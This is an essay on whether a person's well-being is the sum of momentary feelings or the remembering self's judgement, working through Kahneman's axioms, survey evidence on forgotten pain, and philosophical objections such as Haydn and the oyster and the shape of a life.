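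Kahneman's own experience suggests that the pleasure of remembering is usually too brief to explain much. He called a three-week trip to Antarctica the best holiday of his life, but estimated that he had spent only about 25 minutes thinking about it in the next four years. Looking through his photographs would have taken another hour. Three weeks contain about 20,000 waking minutes. For 85 minutes of remembering to provide as much pleasure as the trip, each minute would have to be about 240 times as enjoyable as an average minute in Antarctica.

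Kahneman allowed that he might revisit his memories less than most people do. But even someone who spends ten times as long remembering would need each minute of it to be 24 times as enjoyable as a minute of the trip. People who choose holidays for their memories must either overestimate how much they will enjoy remembering or care about something besides that enjoyment. They might want to have walked the whole trail. Someone with that aim could choose the hike even knowing that they would forget it, and neither their feelings on the trail nor their memories would fully measure what they wanted.

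### The operation that the patient forgets

Kahneman asks a parallel question about pain, whether you would accept an operation without anaesthetic if you were certain to forget it. Pollock reports that, according to Kahneman, many people would, including Kahneman himself. Pollock doesn't share the intuition and says he is "quite protective" of his experiencing self. Kahneman identified with his remembering self and compared his experiencing self to a stranger.

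Much depends on what the patient forgets. Coninx, Ling and McCarroll, in *The Heterogeneity of Pain Memory and Pain Amnesia*, distinguish three ways of remembering pain: knowing facts about it, reliving what it felt like, and having learned to avoid what caused it. The man with the toasters has lost all three. A patient who agreed to the operation would probably still know that it had been agonising, and might panic at the smell of a hospital without knowing why. If so, the operation would go on causing distress, and a patient might refuse it partly for that reason.

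Even if the drug erased everything, Hare would deny that anyone who fully understood the pain could be indifferent to it. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, examines the principle behind this, which is that if I fully know what I would want in some situation, I must now want the same thing for that situation, just as strongly. The patient on the operating table would desperately want the pain to stop, so by Hare's principle, anyone who fully knew this would now be just as strongly against the pain.

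Rabinowicz doubts that the principle always holds. I can know that I would want to hurt people if I were a sadist without now wanting to hurt people in that case. This exception doesn't help the person who is indifferent to the operation, since there is nothing corrupt about wanting agony to stop. But Hare thought the principle followed from the meaning of "I", and Rabinowicz suggests that it might instead be a requirement of rationality. If so, Kahneman could fully understand the pain and still not care about it, although he might be irrational not to.

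### What people say about pain they will forget

Shardlow, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 325 adults about a similar choice in *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory*. They asked participants to imagine having one of two forms of an invented brain disease. One form required an hour of intensely painful radiation that the patient would remember after a night's sleep, and the other required ten hours that the patient would never remember. Both treatments worked equally well.

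Some participants imagined that the treatment was still to come. Others imagined that it was over but that they did not know which one they had received. The researchers asked participants either which patient they would rather be or which news they hoped to hear from the nurse.

| When the treatment takes place | Question | Preferred ten forgotten hours |
|---|---|---|
| Future | Which news they hoped to hear | 11 of 79 (14%) |
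| Future | Which patient they would rather be | 8 of 84 (10%) |
| Past | Which news they hoped to hear | 33 of 81 (41%) |
| Past | Which patient they would rather be | 22 of 81 (27%) |

Only 19 of the 163 people who imagined a future treatment (12%) preferred the ten-hour one that they would forget. This is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's claim that people think of their future as anticipated memories. People who cared only about memories should have preferred the longer treatment, because it would leave no memory of pain.

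The survey doesn't refute what Kahneman said about the operation, because people can discount forgotten pain without ignoring it. If someone gives forgotten pain a third of the usual weight, ten hours of it count as more than three hours of ordinary pain. That person could reasonably prefer one hour of remembered pain to ten forgotten hours and still accept a short operation they would forget.

The scenario also stated the number of hours, which made duration hard to overlook, and nobody actually had to undergo the pain. Shardlow and colleagues add that people may have wanted to avoid dreading ten hours of pain as well as the pain itself. Even so, people making a choice can evidently care about pain that nobody will look back on. We can therefore learn something from choices about how people value experience, at least when they know how long it will last.

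### Caring about pain that is over

Participants were more willing to accept the forgotten hours when the treatment was in the past. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known example of this attitude in 1984. You wake up in hospital, where patients take a drug that makes them forget their operations. You don't know whether you had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. Parfit thought you would hope to have had the ten hours, even though your life would then contain more pain.

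Shardlow and colleagues describe earlier surveys that partly support him. In a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues, most adults preferred ten painful events in their past to one in their future if they would never remember them. When their memories were about to return, they showed no clear preference. Fear of painful memories evidently made them less willing to choose past pain, so a survey in which people keep their memories can make them seem more concerned about past pain itself than they are.

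A person can hope that a pain is already over and still care about it afterwards. To test how indifferent people were to past pain, Shardlow and colleagues asked another 89 adults about the past treatment and let them say that they had no preference. This time 42 preferred the remembered hour (47%), 29 preferred the ten forgotten hours (33%), and 18 had no preference (20%).

The researchers then made the preferred treatment longer. Among the 29 people who had chosen ten forgotten hours, about 60% switched by the time the treatment reached 25 hours, so past pain probably mattered to them. About a quarter would not switch even at 100 hours. They are the clearest cases of people who give no weight to past pain they can't remember, and they made up only about 8% of the sample.

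The 29 also chose from a list of reasons. Ten said that if they couldn't remember the pain, in some sense it hadn't happened to them, which is close to Kahneman's remark about the stranger. Another seven said that the pain was over, which would apply equally to pain they remembered. The remaining twelve said it was less unpleasant to have had ten hours of pain they couldn't remember than one hour they could.

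Some people wanted to keep even painful memories. About a quarter of those who preferred the remembered hour said they would never switch to the forgotten treatment, even if both lasted ten hours. Six of the 42 said their main reason was that they would rather not forget parts of their lives, including the bad parts. A doctor who erased the memory with a drug might spare them some distress but would also take away something they wanted to keep.

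## What is the case for counting every moment?

Someone who has forgotten an operation can't say how much it hurt, but a minute-by-minute record of the pain would still show it. That record then has to be turned into an overall score. Edgeworth took the area under the curve that his imagined instrument would draw, and Mitrouchev (2023) describes most of the happiness research that Kahneman and his co-authors did over about twenty years as an attempt to put that idea into practice. The curve's highest point or average height would also give a single number, and the remembering self seems to use something like those.

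In their 1997 paper, Kahneman and colleagues proved that anyone who accepts three fairly modest principles must evaluate an episode by adding up the value of its moments.

### The three axioms

The theory describes an episode by its utility profile, *f*, which gives the moment utility *f*(*t*) at each time *t*, with zero for a neutral moment. Time *t* is counted from the start of the episode, so the profile doesn't include a date. In the axioms, *f* & *g* means that *g* immediately follows *f*, *f* ≽ *g* means that *f* is at least as good in total as *g*, and *f* ~ *g* means that they are equally good.

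The numbers can be crude. The person has to be able to tell which of two moments felt better and to recognise a neutral one, but −8 needn't be twice as bad as −4. Kahneman and colleagues think a neutral point is realistic because temperature has one. If you put one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold, even though the water temperatures differ.

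1. Neutral time changes nothing. If *n* is neutral throughout, then *f* & *n* ~ *f*.
2. Raising the utility of a moment never lowers the total. If *f* and *g* last equally long and *f*(*t*) ≥ *g*(*t*) at every *t*, then *f* ≽ *g*.
3. Replacing a part by a better part improves the whole. If *f* is better than *g*, then *f* & *h* is better than *g* & *h*, and *h* & *f* is better than *h* & *g*.

Axiom 1 lets us compare episodes of different lengths by padding the shorter one with neutral time. Axiom 3 contains separability, the assumption that the value of one period does not depend on what the person felt before or after it. If one evening is better than another, having the better evening improves the day, whatever the morning felt like.

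A person who judges by the peak-end rule breaks Axiom 1. If five neutral minutes followed discomfort ratings of 2, 5 and 8, the average of the worst and last ratings would fall from 8 to 4, although nothing good had happened.

### From the axioms to a sum

Theorem 1 states that the three axioms hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by

∫ *v*(*f*(*t*)) d*t*

Here *v* is a function that rescales moment utility before summing. It is zero for a neutral moment and never falls as moment utility rises. The theorem also needs the technical assumptions that any two profiles are comparable and that tiny changes in feeling never abruptly reverse a comparison.

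The proof starts with profiles that stay at one level within each of a series of equal time slots. By Axioms 1 and 3, a comparison of what happens in some slots doesn't depend on the levels in the others. A 1968 result by W. M. Gorman then shows that the ranking must come from scoring each slot and adding the scores. By Axiom 1, adding a neutral hour before or after another hour doesn't change its value, so the two orders are equally good. Every slot must therefore use the same scoring rule, which gives *v*. Making the slots shorter and shorter turns the sum into an integral.

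The function *v* determines how long an experience at one intensity must last to be as good or bad as an experience at another. If one minute at −8 is as bad as three minutes at −4, then *v*(−8) is three times *v*(−4), even though −8 is only twice −4. Health economists make the same kind of comparison when they judge, in an example from Kahneman and Riis, that ten years on dialysis are worth eight years in perfect health.

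Suppose *v* is −1 for a discomfort of 2, −4 for a discomfort of 5 and −12 for a discomfort of 8. If each level lasts five minutes, the total for 2-5-8 is 5 × (−1 − 4 − 12) = −85. The total for 8-5-2 is also −85, because it adds the same three numbers. Kahneman and colleagues state the corollary that total utility depends only on how much time the person spends at each level.

Temporal monotonicity follows from Axioms 1 and 2, without Axiom 3. If five neutral minutes are added to 2-5-8, the total stays the same by Axiom 1. If those minutes are then replaced with five minutes at a discomfort of 4, the total cannot rise by Axiom 2, so 2-5-8-4 cannot be better than 2-5-8. Someone who rejects the theorem because they think the order of feelings matters can therefore still accept that the longer cold-water trial was no better than the short one.

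The 1997 paper also has a cardinal version, for ratings in which the size of a difference means something. It replaces Axiom 3 with a fourth axiom: if we raise the moment utility of two profiles by the same amount for the same length of time, their ranking doesn't change. Theorem 2 states that Axioms 1, 2 and 4 hold if and only if total utility ranks profiles by

∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

with no rescaling. Multiplying pain ratings by minutes, as in the earlier estimates of what a return visit for a colonoscopy would have to be worth, assumes this version.

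Axiom 4 is a much stronger assumption than it looks. Suppose a minute at −8 is followed by one at 0. Improving the first minute by a point gives −7 and 0, while improving the second gives −8 and 1. Under the axiom, these are equally good, so a point of relief from severe pain is worth no more than a point of mild pleasure. That is reasonable if the person chose the numbers with such trade-offs in mind, but few patients do that when a nurse asks for a number from 0 to 10.

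Loren Fryxell, in *A Theory of Experienced Utility and Utilitarianism*, starts from other axioms and derives a similar sum, an integral over time of how strongly a person prefers what is happening at each instant. The approach therefore isn't limited to pleasure and pain. In *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025), Alexandrie says the view that such an integral can represent lifetime well-being is compelling and commonly held.

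### Why every date counts the same

The theory gives an hour of pain the same weight whether it comes this year or in twenty years, because the profile has no date. This time neutrality departs from ordinary economics, which usually accepts that a rational person can discount the future. Kahneman and colleagues explain that a person makes a decision at a particular moment, and from there the near future seems more important. Total utility can be calculated only once the whole profile is available, so the date of the calculation doesn't matter.

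The practical difference is greatest for actions with quick benefits and slow harms. If an hour of heavy drinking leads to ten hours of hangover, the total is positive only if the drinking is, on average, more than ten times as good as the hangover is bad. Discounting makes the hangover count for less, and duration neglect means its length hardly counts. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect partly explains why some addicts don't regret their addiction.

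Moments can have equal weight and still differ in their consequences. Kahneman and Riis give the example of graduating from college, which people look forward to for years and often recall, and which may lead to a new career. The feelings that come before and after it all count, and so do the few minutes on the stage, but only for as much as they feel good.

### Where the theory applies

The proof does not show that feelings are what matters. Kahneman and colleagues leave that to a separate value judgement, which they think would make experience relevant to some human outcomes but not all. They also offer two ways to understand the theory. It can set a standard for looking back, as grammar sets a standard for speech, or it can define what a benevolent planner should maximise.

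Kahneman used "objective happiness" to mean the total calculated from a person's reports of how each moment feels. The reports are subjective because only the person can say how a moment feels, but the total is objective in that a fixed rule, rather than the person's memory, combines them. In 1999 he wrote that, as a first approximation, it makes sense to call a woman, Helen, objectively happy in March if she spent most of the month doing things she would rather have continued than stopped, little of it in situations she wanted to escape, and not too much of it in between. He also wrote that year that policy should aim to increase objective well-being, not satisfaction.

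In 2000, Kahneman described objective happiness as only one part of a good life. By 2005, he and Riis had given up his earlier view that people's evaluations of their lives were merely flawed indicators of objective happiness. Many objections to counting every moment are strong against his 1999 claim but much weaker against these later positions.

### Does the order of feelings matter?

Kahneman and Riis argue that the order of events affects how good an experience is only by changing how those events feel. A large lunch followed by a strenuous game of tennis makes a worse afternoon than the same two things the other way round. The tennis is less enjoyable after lunch, so it has lower moment utility, and the sum of moment utilities already includes that loss.

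They apply the same reasoning to someone who wins the lottery twice in two months. Winning $1,000 and then $1,000,000 is better than the reverse, because a new millionaire would get little joy from another $1,000. Perhaps the second prize would have to be $100,000 to match the joy of an unexpected $1,000. If so, $1,000 followed by $1,000,000 has the same total utility as $1,000,000 followed by $100,000, which they find reasonable. They also imagine a woman of 60 who was much happier in one decade than in another, but we know only that the two decades were her thirties and her forties, not which was happier. They see no compelling reason for the evaluation of her life to depend on which it was.

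In *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, Adler (2013) calls this a bare assertion. He points out that some people prefer lives in which income or health improves, and that they might also prefer lives in which happiness improves.

The lunch and the lottery explain why many apparent counterexamples fail, but they give no reason to reject a preference for improvement that remains when every feeling is held fixed. Someone with such a preference may be counting the same thing twice, since the pleasure of noticing that life is getting better is a feeling and already belongs in the profile. If they still prefer the improving life after accounting for that, they think a life's shape matters in its own right, which the theory assumes is false without proving it.

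### Facts that a person learns later

An honest report of a moment can only include what the person knows at the time. Alexandrova (2005) argues in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* that people sometimes learn things later that rightly change their judgement of how well they were doing.

One of her examples is a person who is elated by a rival's failure, later feels ashamed of it, and decides on reflection that the elation was not really happiness. In another, which she takes from the philosopher L. W. Sumner, a woman lives happily with a partner who is secretly using her. When the woman finds out, she might decide that she was happy but not doing well, or that she was neither. In a third, a mountaineer looks back on a long and gruelling expedition as the best that life can offer, regardless of how its individual moments felt.

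A defender of the sum could answer that shame is unpleasant, so it lowers the total when the person feels it. Alexandrova thinks this is inadequate because the person judges not only that they feel bad now, but also that they were not happy then. Counting a few unpleasant moments of shame in the following week doesn't account for that second judgement.

But Alexandrova accepts that nothing learned later can change how the past felt. Her examples are about well-being as the person judges it, which includes whether they are living up to their own values. They show that the sum of feelings can't replace that judgement, and so they count against what Kahneman said about policy in 1999, but the sum could still be a good measure of the feelings themselves.

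The deceived woman revises her opinion because she has learned something, whereas the students in the cold-water experiment who chose the longer trial had learned nothing new about it. They relied on a memory that barely reflected how long it lasted. We can therefore respect the woman's revised judgement without respecting theirs.

Alexandrova concludes that the right measure depends on the situation. When doctors decide how to carry out a colonoscopy, pain may be all that matters, and objective happiness is then the correct measure. In courts and prisons, fairness may matter more than how anyone feels. For a decision such as whether disabled people need more social workers, she suggests that an interviewer could show people the record of their feelings and invite them to revise it in light of their values.

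### Can all feelings go on one scale?

The theory requires that any two moments be comparable, even if one contains a headache and the other a pang of guilt. Kahneman and Riis admit that people may not be able to make such comparisons through untrained introspection. Their best argument for a single scale is that people and other animals constantly have to choose between approaching something and avoiding it. A hungry animal that smells both food and danger has to approach or retreat, so its brain must have some way of weighing the two on a common scale.

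It is hard to say what enjoyable experiences have in common. In a review of Roger Crisp's *Reasons and the Good*, Heathwood notes that sunbathing, drinking cold lemonade, solving a crossword clue and watching a good drama don't seem to share any one feeling. Crisp compares enjoyable experiences to colours, which look quite different from each other but are all colours. Heathwood prefers the view that an experience is enjoyable because the person likes it. For example, a professional taster may stop enjoying a wine after the hundredth sip but still recognise exactly the same taste.

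If Heathwood is right, feelings that don't resemble each other can be measured on the same scale, because the scale measures how much the person likes them. This fits Kahneman's idea of asking people whether they want the present moment to continue. But Alexandrova points out that someone might rate a drug-induced high as pleasant and still want to escape from it, so asking whether a moment is pleasant can get a different answer from asking whether the person wants it to continue.

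Mixed feelings are a further difficulty. Adler cites evidence that pleasure and pain arise in separate parts of the brain that can be active together, and that the link between people's reports of positive and negative moods is surprisingly weak. Nostalgia, for example, can be sweet and painful at once. Kahneman replied that the pleasure and pain systems tend to inhibit each other. Pleasant pictures make people startle less at a loud noise, and disgusting ones make them startle more. He also thought the brain might calculate the difference between the two systems, which would give every moment one net value. Adler doubts that this settles the matter, because an hour of evenly balanced bittersweet feeling may not be worth the same as an hour of feeling very little.

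People who agree on how to rank moments could still disagree about episodes. Adler imagines a person who has three pleasant experiences, with A better than B and B better than C. Two observers accept this ranking and obey all the axioms, but they weigh intensity against time differently. The first thinks an hour of A is worth two hours of B, and an hour of B is worth two of C. The second thinks an hour of each is worth three hours of the next.

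| | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an hour of C | 1 | 1 |
| Value of an hour of B | 2 | 3 |
| Value of an hour of A | 4 | 9 |
| Two hours of B and one of C | 5 | 7 |
| One hour of A | 4 | 9 |

The first observer prefers the three milder hours and the second prefers the single hour of A. The theorem proves that each has some function *v*, but it doesn't establish whose function is right. Adler concludes that totals for a whole country would also depend on who did the ranking.

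Kahneman and Riis partly answer this by comparing how much time people spend at each level. If one woman spends at least as much time as another above every point on the scale, and more above some, then her total is at least as high for any *v*. They say this comparison rarely fails, which Adler calls pure speculation. It does fail in Adler's own example. With two neutral hours added to make the lengths equal, the hour of A has more time at the top of the scale, while the other profile has more time above zero. The observers then disagree about values, and better measurement of feelings wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

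### Is there more to welfare than pleasure?

Adler compares two men with the same income, health, job and social life. Cheery is always upbeat but forgets much of what happens to him and knows rather little. Grumpy's mood is neutral or slightly worse, but he notices the sights and sounds around him, remembers his past in rich detail and has educated himself in several fields. Adler thinks it is far from clear that Cheery has the better life, although Cheery's total moment utility is obviously higher.

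This example doesn't depend on anything outside the two men's minds. Grumpy's memories and knowledge are part of his mental life, so even someone who thinks only experiences matter could prefer his life to Cheery's. Counting pleasure and pain is one of several ways to value experience.

Adler thinks the best argument for counting only experiences starts from the idea that what is good for you must have something to do with you. Suppose you meet a stranger on a train, hope that his projects succeed, and never hear of him again. If they do succeed, you have got what you wanted, but you are no better off. Counting only experiences would explain why, since his success doesn't change your experience. Adler replies that this view rules out too much, because a person's body is also part of them, and so are their efforts to achieve things, to learn and to form relationships.

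He also rejects the common argument, which he finds in the economist Richard Layard's work, that health and freedom matter only because they make people happy. Health can be good in itself and also cause happiness. Happiness causes health too, and nobody concludes from this that happiness has no value in itself.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), also criticises equating welfare with objective happiness. He argues that welfare economists do better to measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. But preferences are an awkward standard in the cases that led Kahneman to measure experience. The man with amnesia is indifferent between his toasters, and the cold-water students preferred the trial with more pain. To avoid endorsing these preferences, an economist would have to ask what people would prefer if they were better informed, and much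 of the information the students lacked was about how long the pain lasted.

Kahneman's later position survives these objections quite well. He wrote in 2000 that a meaningful, satisfying and cheerful life is better than an equally meaningful and satisfying one that is sad or tense. Almost everyone can accept this, including Alexandrova, but she says it makes feelings one consideration among others and doesn't show that a good life needs a high score for them. The theory is then limited to adding up the part of welfare that consists of feelings. How much that part matters compared with knowledge or achievement is a separate question, which hardly arises in cases like holding a hand in cold water.

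### Haydn and the oyster

Adding up pleasures has the strange consequence that a life of mild pleasure, if it lasts long enough, can be better than a much richer one. In a story that Crisp first published in 1997, you are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you a choice of two lives on Earth. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who writes wonderful music, is successful, popular and cheerful, and dies at 77. The other is the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as you like.

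Suppose the average moment of Haydn's life, after rescaling by *v*, is a thousand times as good as a moment of the oyster's. After 77,000 years, the oyster's total exceeds Haydn's. A larger ratio only delays this, but most people would still choose to be Haydn.

Crisp defends the view that only enjoyment matters by claiming that Haydn's life contains more enjoyment than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives. He imagines someone who has just finished *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time and has also had a glass of lemonade. He says she could claim that she would never enjoy the lemonade as much as the novel, no matter how long she kept drinking.

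Heathwood finds this nearly inconceivable. He thinks that if the reader did say it, she would probably mean that the lemonade could never be as important to her, or as good. If she meant the amount of enjoyment, it would follow that Heathwood will get more enjoyment from the next Mark Twain quotation he hears than everyone in history combined has got from great meals and massages.

Theorem 1 allows a different way to avoid the conclusion about the oyster. The function *v* must never fall as pleasure increases, but it can stay at zero for low levels of pleasure, so the mildest pleasures might have no value. The oyster's total would then be zero however long it lived. But a million years of mild pleasure would also be worth no more than a million years of dreamless sleep, which is also hard to believe.

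We may prefer Haydn's life partly because it is more varied. Heathwood notes that we would also reject thousands of years spent enjoying the same mathematical proof over and over, although that is hardly a crude pleasure. A total that depends only on the time at each level doesn't reflect this, because the thousandth repetition adds as much as the first if it feels as good. Someone who objects to the monotony should therefore reject Axiom 3, but may still accept adding up long, mild pleasures if they are varied enough.

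The preference for Haydn could also reflect duration neglect. Nobody can imagine a million years, and a person who pictures one typical moment from each life will prefer Haydn's, whatever length the angel mentions. People do take duration into account when they compare two options side by side, as they do here, but the experiments that showed this used minutes and hours. This possibility makes the intuition weaker evidence against adding up moments than it first seems, though it doesn't prove that the oyster has the better life.

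### Can a long mild pain be worse than a brief agony?

The same dispute arises about pain, where it has practical consequences. In 2018, Hungerford considered a chicken whose slaughter takes 30 seconds, while the rest of her life lasts 47 days, or 135,360 times as long. If badness is intensity multiplied by time, the slaughter matters more than the rest of her life only if it is more than 135,360 times as bad per second. Schuck-Paim and colleagues, writing in 2022 about the welfare of such chickens, instead gave priority to preventing the most extreme pain, however long milder pain lasts.

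In 1999 the philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld took a position between these. He thought that an hour of pain is worse than four hours of pain a quarter as intense, and that he would accept far more than four hours of the milder pain to avoid the hour of intense pain. Theorem 1 allows this, because *v* can fall much more steeply than the ratings do. If an hour at −8 is as bad as fifty hours at −2, then *v*(−8) is fifty times *v*(−2). His view conflicts only with the cardinal version, which uses the ratings as they stand, so someone who holds that version would have to reject his view or change the ratings.

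Magnus Vinding went further in 2020, arguing that one instance of extreme suffering is worse than any number of instances of mild suffering. No function *v* can represent this view unless mild pain isn't bad at all. If a minute of agony has a value of −10,000 and a minute of mild pain −1, a week of mild pain totals −10,080, which is worse than the minute of agony.

Vinding's view conflicts with the technical assumption that tiny changes in feeling don't abruptly reverse a comparison. Reducing the agony very slightly, again and again, eventually leaves only a mild ache. If no length of mild pain is as bad as the agony, then somewhere along the way there must be two almost indistinguishable pains where no amount of the milder one, even a thousand years, could be as bad as a minute of the other. Defenders of the view have to accept this threshold or explain how to avoid it, while those who reject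 the view have to accept that enough mild headaches would be worse than torture.

Michael Huemer argued in 2008 that people don't really treat the worst harms as beyond comparison with minor ones. Many say that one death is worse than any number of mild headaches, yet few would support a drastic cut in the speed limit, which would save lives and would only make travel less convenient. Road accidents also cause agony, so the same argument applies to extreme pain. However, the argument relies on what people tolerate, and they may be wrong to tolerate so much harm.

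Health surveys give some evidence that intensity and duration interact. In a 2007 study, Stalmeier and colleagues found that some people would rather live in a severe state of ill health than die, but only up to a certain length of time. If the state feels equally bad throughout and being dead counts as zero, this preference breaks Axiom 3, because two periods that are each better than nothing should never be worse than nothing when joined.

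A defender of the theory would reply that the state doesn't feel the same throughout. One respondent in a 1995 study by Gudex and Dolan said that you wouldn't mind some severe conditions for a month, but that ten years would be unbearable, which suggests that each day gets worse as the illness goes on. If so, the later days have lower moment utility, and the judgment is consistent with the axiom. But these were mostly predictions. In 2003, Myers and colleagues studied people who had various health conditions. Those who had lived with a condition for longer did not rate it as worse than those who had developed it more recently, though the study may have included too few severely ill patients to test the idea properly.

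## What is the case for trusting the later judgement?

The sum of a person's feelings can conflict with their own judgement of their life. A nurse might spend thirty years on a cancer ward, with a lot of exhaustion and grief. The sum of her feelings at work might well be lower than that of a colleague who left for a comfortable office job. Yet she remembers the bad nights well and says she would choose the ward again. Anyone who goes by the sum must conclude that she is wrong about which life was better for her.

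Three arguments support trusting the nurse's later judgement. She may have an authority over her own life that an observer calculating its value lacks. Later events may have given her hardest years a value they did not have at the time. She may also want a life she can look back on with satisfaction. All three arguments are weaker for the students in the cold-water experiment, who also preferred the option that was worse in total.

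### Authority over one's own life

The philosopher L. W. Sumner gave the argument from authority its best-known form in his 1996 book *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics*. He argued that welfare is how well a life goes for the person living it, so it must depend on that person's point of view. In his account, a happy person is satisfied with their life, meaning that they both judge it to be going well by their own standards and feel good about it. He treats a person's own report of how well their life is going as decisive unless there is reason to think it is uninformed or the values behind it are not really theirs.

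This view has also influenced psychologists. The psychologist who writes the blog Replication Index co-wrote a 2009 book with Ed Diener and others that treated life satisfaction as the ultimate measure of well-being, and credits Sumner with helping to shape it. The psychologist has since concluded that no single concept of well-being is the right one.

Sumner thought that missing information undermines a verdict only if having it would change how the person responds to their life. If a cold-water student who hadn't noticed which trial was longer would have switched on finding out, his original preference had no authority, even on Sumner's view, but it had authority if he would have kept to his choice.

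People also have more authority on some questions than on others. The nurse is the best judge of how much comforting a dying patient matters to her compared with a good night's sleep, but a diary would be more reliable than her memory for how many nights she slept badly in her first year on the ward.

Sumner's argument also doesn't favour later verdicts over earlier ones. If the nurse is content with her life at 45, bitter about it at 55 and content again at 65, all three verdicts are hers. At 65 she knows how things turned out, but she has also forgotten a good deal. The argument gives her a reason to trust the best-informed verdict, which may not be the most recent.

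### Two lives with the same sum

The argument from shape is about what makes a life good, whoever judges it. *Well-Being and Time* (Velleman, 1991) compares two lives. One begins with deprivation and a troubled youth, then improves through years of struggle to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, then declines through disasters to a miserable old age. Velleman thinks we can imagine the two lives containing equal sums of momentary well-being and still think the improving life is better.

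Dorsey (2015) calls the general idea the "shape of a life hypothesis" and thinks it plausible in its own right. Dorsey's example is a person who suffers disease and disability as a child and ends up at the top of a prestigious advertising firm. We would prefer that life to the same life in reverse order, although both contain equal amounts of success and misfortune.

The hypothesis conflicts with separability, so it threatens the proof that total utility must be a sum. Levine's *happiness over the course of life* describes how a defender of the sum could reply that we all badly want our own happiest times to be still ahead, and that this wish influences how we see other people's lives. The defender could add that once someone has died, nothing is ahead of them, and it no longer matters how their happiness was distributed.

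The reply explains the preference without showing that it is wrong, but the peak-end rule makes the preference seem more doubtful. Suppose we divide each life into four periods and rate the happiness of each period from 0 to 10.

| | Improving life | Declining life |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2-4-6-8 | 8-6-4-2 |
| Sum | 20 | 20 |
| Average of best and last | 8 | 5 |

Someone who judged lives the way people judge a series of discomfort ratings would prefer the improving life, even if a life's shape had no value. We therefore can't treat this preference as a clear insight into what makes a life good.

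Velleman has a better example, though, in which both lives follow the same curve. MIT's *SENSORY Welfare Hedonism*, a set of philosophy course notes, discusses it in detail. Both lives contain ten years of marital strife followed by contentment. In one, you divorce, remarry happily, and see the first marriage as a dead loss. In the other, the same marriage matures, and you come to see the bad years as the foundation of your happiness. Velleman thinks the second life is better because its bad years have been redeemed. In his view, an event's contribution to a life depends on its place in the story, which later events can change.

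A liking for good endings can't explain this preference, since both lives end equally well. A defender of the sum could dispute the example by saying that the couple who stayed together must get some extra pleasure from having come through the quarrelling. A defender who accepts Velleman's stipulation that the feelings are equal has to say that the two lives are equally good. This isn't absurd, because the ten years of quarrelling hurt just as much in both.

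We can also agree with Velleman about the marriages and still judge a life by adding up the goods in it. The couple who stayed together achieved something, while the person who divorced and met someone else may only have been lucky. Levine notes that happiness late in life often results from a person's plans and work but can also come from luck. If the achievement is what we value, we can count it as a separate good alongside the pleasure, and the order of events has no value of its own.

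Velleman's example also leaves it unclear how much depends on how you regard the bad years. A man might convince himself that ten miserable years were necessary when they taught him nothing. If his opinion is enough to redeem them, he can improve his past by deceiving himself. But if the years must actually have contributed to what came later, his opinion is only evidence about the shape of his life, and it can be mistaken. The second reading is more plausible, but it means that the argument from shape gives no special standing to the remembering self, since a biographer with good sources might judge the shape better.

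### Jen's extra years

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies of how people judge whole lives. LitCharts describes one of these lives, in which a fictitious woman called Jen never married or had children, was extremely happy throughout, and died instantly and painlessly in a car crash. Some participants read that she died at 30, others at 60. In another version, she lived for five more years, which were pleasant but less so than the earlier ones.

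Diener and colleagues found that thirty more years of great happiness made no difference to how people rated a woman's life, but five more years of mild happiness lowered their ratings substantially. They called this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. They also found that people rated a terrible life as more desirable if it had some moderately bad years added at the end. They named this reverse effect after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the Russian writer who survived the Soviet labour camps.

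To see what rule the participants might have been using, suppose that each very happy year is worth 8, each mildly happy year 4, and a neutral year 0.

| Jen's age at death | Sum | Average | Average of best and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 240 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 35, with five milder years | 260 | 7.4 | 6 |
| 60 | 480 | 8.0 | 8 |
| 65, with five milder years | 500 | 7.7 | 6 |

The sum increases in both cases, so the participants weren't adding up happiness. Under both of the other rules, dying at 30 or 60 makes no difference, but a plain average would fall only slightly with the extra years. The moderately intense years had a weaker effect when Diener and colleagues put them in the middle of the life. This suggests that people give extra weight to how a life ends, although in *Questioning End Effect* Tully and Meyvis found no extra weight for the endings of ordinary experiences. The end of a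 life may be different because people treat it as the end of a story.

Kahneman writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that he didn't believe reasonable people would rate Jen's longer life as worse if they saw both versions. At his urging, the researchers had each participant rate the shorter and the longer life one right after the other, and the extra years still made her life seem worse. Students' parents and older friends answered the same way.

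Five more happy years can't lower Jen's total happiness, so anyone who said they did was making a mistake. Desirability is harder to assess, because a reader might think that a life which fades is a worse one to have had, as Velleman's argument would allow. But if someone had offered Jen the five years on the morning of the crash, she would surely have accepted them, and so, presumably, would most of the people who rated the longer life as worse. A wish to escape pain can't explain accepting them, because the extra years are something good, unlike the dry towel in the cold-water thought experiment.

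People's ratings of a life can even depend on what happens after it ends. Rozin and Stellar (2009), in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives*, found that a reversal of fortune after someone's death changed how good and how happy people thought the life had been. The effect was unrelated to how religious participants were or how engaging a story the life made. A scientist's life might be better if her theory is proved right after she dies, but it can't have been happier, because she never found out.

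### Kahneman changes his mind

The argument from what people want is the one that persuaded Kahneman. His earlier chapter, *Objective happiness* (Kahneman, 1999), still took the sum of moments as the standard and warned that judging episodes in retrospect can yield "absurd preferences". In the *Preface* to the same book, Kahneman, Diener and Schwarz expected real-time measures eventually to become the standard for measuring the pleasures and pains of a life, and urged countries to start collecting them. But they accepted that neither the balance of pleasure and pain nor life satisfaction is all there is to the quality of a life.

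In 2005, Kahneman and Riis argued for measuring people's evaluations of their lives as well as their experiences, because evaluations influence decisions and "people care deeply about the narrative of their life". Kahneman put more weight on people's aims in a December 2010 interview, published as Jarden's *An Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2011). He said he could no longer equate well-being with experienced utility because people wanted life satisfaction, "the goal that they are primarily interested in".

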